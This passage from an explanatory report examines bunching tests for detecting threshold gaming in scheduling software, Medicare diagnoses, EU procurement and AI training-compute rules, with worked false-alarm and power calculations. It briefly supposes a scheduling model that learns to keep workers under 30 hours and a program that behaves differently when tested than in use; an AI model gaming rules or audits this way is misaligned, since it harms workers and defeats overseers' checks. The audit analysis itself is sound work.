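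The test on real data is much weaker. Insurers' claims data are not widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 Medicare enrollees and treated each US state as a decision-maker. They ranked the states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.294, was with the share of outpatient therapy providers that were for-profit (p = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, about five would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, so this correlation is little evidence that the ranking reflects gaming.

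To apply the method to working hours, an auditor could treat each scheduling product as a decision-maker and predict how it would have scheduled another employer's workers. The data would have to include everything else that affects hours, such as each worker's availability and how busy the restaurant is. The method attributes any remaining difference to gaming, so a product popular with restaurants that stay open late could rank badly for innocent reasons. It also assumes that all decision-makers face the same rewards, which is false if only some of the employers are large enough to owe the penalty. Some product will always rank worst, even if none of them is gaming the threshold. Chang and colleagues recommend first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

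### Running the program again with a different threshold

The comparisons so far depend on events outside the auditor's control, such as a new law or a change of vendor. *Not all algorithms wear computers* (Lumley, 2020), a short comment on the drug study, points out that researchers needed such an event because nobody can make the federal courts decide simulated cases. An auditor can, in principle, run an algorithm on any cases.

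The auditor first reruns the program on its original inputs, including expected customers, wages and workers' availability, and checks that it produces the same schedules. If the program uses random numbers, the auditor runs it several times to see how much the schedules vary by chance. The auditor then changes the threshold from 30 hours to, say, 33, leaves everything else the same, and runs the program again.

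| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The pile-up moves to just under 33 hours | The program responds to the threshold it receives |
| The pile-up stays just under 30 hours | A fixed cap, standard shift lengths, or a pattern the program learned from past schedules |
| The program's schedules show no pile-up at either value, but the published ones do | Managers changed the schedules afterward |

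If the pile-up moves, that is strong evidence that the threshold affects the program's output, because nothing else has changed. A pile-up that doesn't move is harder to interpret. A manager may have set a 29-hour limit in the program because of the law, and that limit won't change when the legal threshold does. To check for this, the auditor can remove the limit and run the program again. A model trained on years of schedules in which managers kept people at 29 hours may also keep producing 29-hour schedules whatever the stated threshold. To test for this, the auditor would have to retrain the model on different schedules. A language model might also apply the real 30-hour rule from its training data, even if its instructions give another number.

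To run this test, an auditor needs a working copy of the program version the employer used, the employer's settings, the stored inputs, and permission to change the threshold. Records of the finished schedules are not enough. The threshold may appear in more than one setting, such as one for a fixed cap and another for the penalty, so the auditor also needs documentation or help from the vendor to find every instance. If the employer has overwritten the old forecasts or the vendor has replaced the model, an exact rerun may be impossible.

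Regulators increasingly ask companies for test copies of their algorithms, according to *The reality gap*, an article from the economics consultancy Oxera. Oxera argues that a perfect copy of a large online platform is often infeasible, because the platform reacts constantly to its users, privacy law restricts the data, and investigations have deadlines. It suggests checking whether the same factors predict outcomes in the copy and in the live system. In a hypothetical example, a marketplace's ownership of a product has an importance score of 0.35 in the live rankings but only 0.05 in the copy, which suggests the copy leaves out something important.

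A scheduling program for one restaurant is much easier to copy than an online marketplace, but its decisions depend on its earlier ones. Because the 30-hour rule applies to average hours, the hours the program assigns in January affect what it can assign in November. The auditor must therefore rerun the whole measurement period and feed each week's results into the next. A worker whose hours fall may also quit or ask for different shifts, and the stored inputs do not show what that worker would have done under another threshold. This makes the results more reliable for the first few weeks than for the end of the year.

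The program might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's engine software did. The auditor can partly guard against this by checking that the program's test output matches the schedules it originally produced.

### Ordered, hard-coded or learned

None of these methods can show why the program keeps workers below the threshold. The operator may have set it to keep everyone one hour under the legal limit. The vendor may have written the same rule into the code, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. Or the program may have reached 29-hour schedules on its own by minimizing a cost that included the penalty, much as the simulated firms learned to stay near their limit. All three programs could produce the same pile-up, and if the rule refers to the legal limit rather than a fixed number, the pile-up would move in every case when the auditor changed the threshold.

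To tell whether a person or the program caused the pile-up, the auditor needs other evidence, such as the history of the settings, the source code, training records and messages between the operator and the vendor. A log entry showing that a manager set a 29-hour cap the week before the pile-up appeared would suggest that a person ordered it. If there is no cap in the settings or the code, and the pile-up disappears when the auditor sets the penalty to zero, the program probably found the schedules by minimizing cost.

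Even then, the operator's intent may remain unclear. A manager who enters the penalty as a cost may want the program to avoid it by cutting hours, or may only want an accurate budget. That motive can determine whether a cut in hours is legal. A manager who entered the penalty for budgeting may also notice later that nobody works more than 29 hours and decide to leave the program as it is.

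## Using the test in an audit

Logs, settings and reruns can separate a program's work from a manager's, but no auditor can demand them from every employer in a state. A bunching test needs only the finished records, so it is most useful at the start of an audit, where it helps the auditor decide which employers to ask for more evidence.

### A plan for the audit

Before opening the data, the auditor should write a plan that names the threshold and its safe side, the averaging period, the bin width, the window, the degree of the polynomial, the placebo thresholds, and the size of excess that will lead to a closer look. An auditor who can still change these after seeing the histogram will tend to find something suspicious. If the auditor ran the test in ten independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm about an innocent employer would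 be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Results from different windows on the same data are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

If the auditor publishes the plan in advance, an employer that knows the window runs from 28 to 32 hours can set its software to aim for 27. The auditor can avoid this by filing a sealed, dated copy with another agency and releasing it after the audit.

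Before screening anyone, the auditor should also tell every organization in the pool to keep its draft schedules, settings and input data. A notice sent only to suspects may arrive after the software has overwritten the files, and it reveals that they are under suspicion.

The auditor then runs the same test on every organization, including some with nothing to gain from the threshold, such as employers that already insure their part-time staff. If the test flags 12 percent of those employers, its real false-alarm rate is about 12 percent, even if the formula predicts a different rate.

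The next step is to rank the flagged organizations, but ranking them by percentage excess can mislead. Suppose a small employer has 10 workers just under 30 hours where the auditor expected 5, and a large one has 2,200 where the auditor expected 2,000. The excess is 100 percent for the small employer and 10 percent for the large one, but the small employer's extra workers number only five and could easily be due to chance. One solution is to rank by the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the number of extra workers, which is about zero for the small employer and 108 for the large one. This ranking favors large organizations, so an auditor who also wants to catch small ones should rank them separately.

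The auditor asks for internal records only at this point, starting with the requests that take the least work. The first is for a history of the program's settings, which may settle the question in an afternoon if it contains a 29-hour cap. The auditor then asks for draft schedules and, last, for a rerun with a different threshold, which is the most demanding request.

### How much one employer's records can show

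Suppose the auditor expects 20 of an employer's workers to average between 29 and 30 hours. Even without gaming, the number will vary by chance. If the workers' hours are independent, the count N roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of unrelated events:

P(N ≥ 29) = 1 − Σ e⁻²⁰ × 20ⁿ ÷ n!, summed over n = 0 to 28, ≈ 0.034

An auditor who wants a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent must therefore ignore any count below 29. When the expected count is larger, the required excess is a smaller percentage of it.

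| Expected workers in the last bin | Count needed for a flag | Excess over expectation | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 29 | 45% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 120 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 2,000 | 2,085 | 4% | 3.0% |

With these margins, a small employer can do a good deal of gaming without being detected. If the employer with 20 expected workers in the bin moves 10 more into it, the auditor has only about a 60 percent chance of seeing 29 or more. The employer would have to move about 13 workers for that chance to approach 80 percent.

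These figures also assume that workers' hours are independent of each other, which is doubtful in a workplace. If the same employer schedules people in crews of four who always work the same shifts, the last bin contains five crews on average instead of 20 separate workers, and eight crews are enough to pass the cutoff. Eight or more crews land in the bin by chance about 13 percent of the time, so the false-alarm rate is four times what the auditor intended. The expected count is also estimated from a fitted curve, which adds more error. Results at placebo thresholds and at employers with no motive are a better guide to the true false-alarm rate than the Poisson formula.

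### Screening a thousand employers

Suppose the auditor screens 1,000 employers, of whom 50 game the rule. The test has 80 percent power, meaning it flags 80 percent of the employers who game the rule, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 and about 48 of the remaining 950, so fewer than half of the 88 flagged employers are gaming the rule.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and the same power, the test would flag about 50 employers, and 40 of them would be gaming the threshold. But an auditor cannot get this result just by choosing a stricter cutoff, because the test would then also miss more of the employers who are gaming. In a standard one-sided test, keeping the power at 80 percent would take about 62 percent more data. With the original data, the power would fall to about 56 percent.

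| Test | Employers flagged | True cases among them | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, 80% power | 88 | 40 | 10 |
| 1% false alarms, 80% power, more data | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1% false alarms, 56% power, original data | 38 | 28 | 22 |

The choice of test depends on what happens to flagged employers. If they get a letter asking for the program's settings, finding 12 more true cases may justify 48 unnecessary letters. If they get a full inspection, the stricter test may be better. The results also depend on how common gaming is. If only 10 of the 1,000 employers gamed the rule, the 5 percent test would flag about 58, and only 8 of those would be true cases.

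Repeating the test on another year's data removes most of the false alarms if they are due to chance. About 32 of the 40 true cases among the 88 flagged employers would fail again, along with only 2 or 3 of the other 48. But an employer whose staff have always worked 29-hour weeks by custom will probably fail every year, so the auditor needs a placebo test or a comparison group to clear that employer.

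### The European procurement screen

The closest precedent for such a screen covered public bodies rather than software. In the European Union, a public body must follow stricter procedures when it buys goods, services or building work above a certain value. Thresholds have included €144,000 for some contracts and €5,548,000 for construction. As in Italy, the body's own cost estimate determines whether a contract is above the threshold.

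Tas (2019), in *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, tested contracting authorities one by one for a jump in the density of estimated costs at the threshold. The database covers more than two million contracts, but an authority can be tested only if enough of its contracts lie near the threshold. About 2,000 authorities had more than 20 such contracts, and about 1,400 had more than 30. Between 10 and 13 percent of the authorities examined had a high probability of bunching.

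Some of those flags are probably false alarms. Tas's breakdown by country counts authorities with a p-value below 0.05, and about 5 percent of authorities that weren't bunching would fall below that cutoff by chance. If the overall figure uses the same cutoff and the test had 80 percent power, between 7 and 11 percent of authorities were bunching, and between a third and a half of the flags were false alarms. With only 20 or 30 contracts near the line, the test probably had less power than that for many authorities, so it may have missed others that were bunching.

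The flagged authorities used competitive procedures less often, local firms were more likely to win their contracts, and the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly. Tas also found that prices of contracts below the threshold were 18 to 28 percent higher, on average, when the authority had an elevated probability of bunching. These differences suggest that the authorities were not flagged by chance alone, since a randomly chosen group would not differ from the rest in these ways. The differences could still reflect the kind of authority involved, because authorities with many contracts near the threshold are the easiest to flag and may also buy different things.

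Bunching is not always associated with poor results. In Italy, Coviello and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that US federal contracts subject to more scrutiny performed worse afterward.

When individual public bodies have too few contracts to test, the auditor can pool the contracts of similar bodies. FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement* (2015) reports that central administrations in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö accounted for most of the bunching in Swedish purchases of supplies and services. Pooling narrows the search, but it would also flag an honest office in Stockholm, so the auditor still has to examine each office separately.

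### What the test misses

A program can avoid a pile-up by spreading workers over a wider range. Suppose an employer has 20 workers in every one-hour bin, and its software moves 40 of them from between 30 and 38 hours to below the 30-hour threshold. If they all land in the last bin below the threshold, it holds 60 workers and the employer is an obvious suspect. If the software spreads them evenly between 22 and 30 hours, each of those bins holds 25, which is under the cutoff of 29. The bins above the threshold hold 15 each, and a drop from 25 to 15 between neighboring bins could be due to chance. Over all 16 bins the shift is large, with 200 workers below the threshold and 120 above it, but the auditor can call it suspicious only by assuming that the distribution would otherwise have been flat across the whole range.

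A decision-maker can also avoid a threshold by changing something other than the running variable. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) found that officials in Colombia avoided a threshold in two ways. Some reduced a contract's value, which produces ordinary bunching. Others divided one contract into several. A €390,000 job split into three contracts of €130,000 leaves nothing just below a €200,000 limit. The auditor can look for splitting by adding up the contracts that the same body gave to the same supplier within a few months and testing the totals. Similarly, an employer might hire people through a staffing agency, so their hours would appear in another company's payroll.

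Carril found that the extra rules above the US threshold discouraged some purchases altogether. Those purchases are missing above the threshold but do not reappear below it, so a test that looks only for excess mass below the threshold will not detect them.

When a rule has several conditions, a threshold matters in only some cases, and including the others weakens the evidence of bunching. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered an AI model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer already under one limit would have had no reason to stay under the other. Similarly, the 30-hour rule matters only to employers that are large enough and do not already offer adequate coverage. Suppose the last bin below 30 hours would normally hold 1,000 workers, 200 of them at employers the rule affects, and those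 employers add 100 more. The excess is 10 percent across all employers but 50 percent among the affected ones, where it is also more than twice as large relative to chance variation. The auditor should therefore test only the cases in which the threshold would decide the outcome.

A threshold that has applied to everyone from the start is harder still to audit, because there is no earlier period or unaffected group for comparison. Comparing employers with one another does not help if they all respond to the threshold. If every restaurant in a city uses the same scheduling product, and the product keeps 15 percent of staff just under 30 hours, the city's average is 15 percent. An auditor who uses that average as the expected share will flag no restaurants, or only those that use the feature slightly more than their neighbors.

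### Other checks and their costs

Second measurements of hours, such as door or till logins, are the best way to detect false timesheets, but the auditor needs legal authority to collect them, and they reveal where named people were and when. They can also be incomplete or wrong, since a cook who never uses the till has no till record and a waiter may log in under a colleague's name. Second measurements won't detect an employer who really cuts hours to 29, because both records will agree.

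Outcome checks can catch gaming that leaves no pile-up. The auditor checks whether workers at an employer lack health coverage more often than similar workers elsewhere, whatever their hours. This would reveal employers who spread workers' hours between 22 and 30 and those who use a staffing agency. In He's simulation, such checks accounted for most of the reduction in harm. But bad outcomes have many causes. Workers may lack coverage because they declined it or could not afford the premium, so the auditor has to investigate more innocent employers.

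Randomized inspection is the only one of these checks that does not require the auditor to guess how the gaming works, but it is inefficient at finding cases. After the screen of 1,000 employers, about 912 remain unflagged, and 10 of them are gaming the rule. An auditor would have to inspect about 91 of these to expect to find one, compared with about two of the flagged employers. The main benefit of random inspection is to show how many cases the screen misses. Without some random inspections, the auditor cannot learn this, and employers who discover what the screen misses can rely on that indefinitely. With a budget for 100 inspections, the auditor might examine all 88 flagged employers and 12 others at random, and combine the random results over several years.

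### Training-compute thresholds

An auditor might hope to apply the same test to the thresholds that laws on advanced AI set for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did a 2023 federal executive order that President Trump later revoked. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

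Because many duties begin at once, the threshold resembles a notch. A developer whose next model would need slightly more than 10²⁵ operations has a reason to stop just short. In the EU, the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk weakens this incentive.

Even if developers did stop just short of a threshold, there are too few models for a convincing test. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Suppose 100 models were trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and another 100 with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The last 10 percent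 below the EU's threshold, from 0.9 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵, would contain 4.6 models on average. To keep the false alarm rate under 3 percent, an auditor could report bunching only if that range contained 10 or more. Even this calculation treats each model as a separate decision, although a few companies make most of the largest models and often build several from one training run.

An auditor would also struggle to obtain the values. Developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders' estimates can fall on the wrong side of a threshold. In a discussion of newly released figures on Anthropic's Claude models, started by backslashN on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), one participant who had guessed that the Opus 4 series initially took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations now thought that several Opus models were probably below 10²⁶. The test would fail with errors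 of that size because it depends on distinguishing 0.95 × 10²⁶ from 1.05 × 10²⁶.

The missing compute values are not a random sample. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large models, warns that those trained with less compute are less likely to have public documentation. Notifications to the Commission would not fill the gap, because developers only have to notify it about models above the threshold. A register of those notifications would omit the models just below it, where bunching would appear.

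Definitions of training compute also differ. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found no standard method for measuring it. They would count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, whereas an explanatory passage of the AI Act also includes later stages such as fine-tuning. They estimated that fine-tuning usually uses about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A model with 0.95 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining would be below the EU's threshold on their definition, but adding 14 percent for fine-tuning would bring it to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. An auditor who mixed figures from the two definitions could create or erase a cluster.

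The hardest problem is that training compute can fall for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Someone who saw only where these models fell relative to the 10²⁶ line might suspect that Anthropic was deliberately staying under it.

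The disclosure gives little support for that suspicion. Anthropic did not list the values, so nobody can check for a cluster just below 10²⁶, but it said that many models used "considerably less". A developer trying to train the most capable model it could below the threshold would have a reason to stop close to it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has proposed a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, and that this could cover more of its own models. A company's stated policy does not prove how it plans its training runs, but efficiency explains the known facts without any gaming.

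A developer that did want to avoid the rules could use the same techniques. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model, for example by training a new one on its outputs, can cut the required compute by up to about a factor of ten. A developer can also have a model do more computation each time it answers a question, which the thresholds do not count. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that this might reduce the training needed for a given capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Such a model would be far below both thresholds, outside the range that a bunching test examines.

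Other evidence is more useful here. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing power can verify how much a developer used, which would give a regulator a second measurement. They recommend using compute only to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then testing what those models can do. McCandlish argues that rules should also consider a model's capabilities, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone can miss strong models. Testing capabilities would catch a dangerous model trained with 10²⁴ operations, whether its developer was avoiding the law or had found a better algorithm.

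### As a lead and as proof

The test is much better suited to scheduling records than to training compute, but even there a flag alone is limited evidence. In the screen of 1,000 employers, a flag at the 5 percent level raised the chance that an employer was gaming the rule from 5 percent to about 46 percent. That is enough to justify a request for settings and logs, but not a penalty. The table compares the test with other methods an auditor might use.

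| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunching test | Finished records of many decisions | That outcomes respond to the threshold, and roughly how many cases moved | Cannot identify who caused the response, or why |
| Code review | Source code and settings | That the program contains a cap or a penalty | May miss behavior that a model learned from data |
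| Logs and messages | Change histories, correspondence | Who ordered a limit, and when | The employer may not have kept them |
| Rerun with another threshold | A working copy and the original inputs | That the program itself responds | Expensive, and sometimes impossible |
| Second measurement | Independent records of the same events | That the official record is false | Noise, privacy and access |
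| Random inspection | Staff time | How much gaming the other methods miss | Finds few cases per visit |

Code review and bunching tests can each find things the other misses. Suppose a reviewer finds a line that adds the health insurance penalty to the cost of any worker who averages 30 hours or more. The line shows that the program considers the threshold, but it may not have changed anyone's schedule, for instance if the restaurant needs everyone for 40 hours. The bunching test can show how many workers the threshold affected. A reviewer who reads a neural network's code will find instructions for multiplying numbers and no mention of 30 hours, even if the network has learned to keep workers below 30 hours. A pile-up of schedules just below the threshold would give the reviewer a reason to pay for a rerun.

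A bunching result is strongest as evidence that the threshold influenced decisions. If a pile-up moves with the threshold when the law changes and is absent at employers with nothing to gain, an auditor can reasonably treat that influence as established for the group. The result is much weaker evidence against a single employer with 20 workers near the line. Where a penalty depends on the employer's motive, a regulator would also need evidence of that motive, such as the memo that set the cap.

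An employer may also offer a clean test result as a defense, but an auditor should accept it only if the test's power is reported with it. For the employer with 20 workers expected just under the legal threshold, a count of 25 is too low for the test to flag, yet that count would also be unsurprising if managers had moved five people under the threshold.
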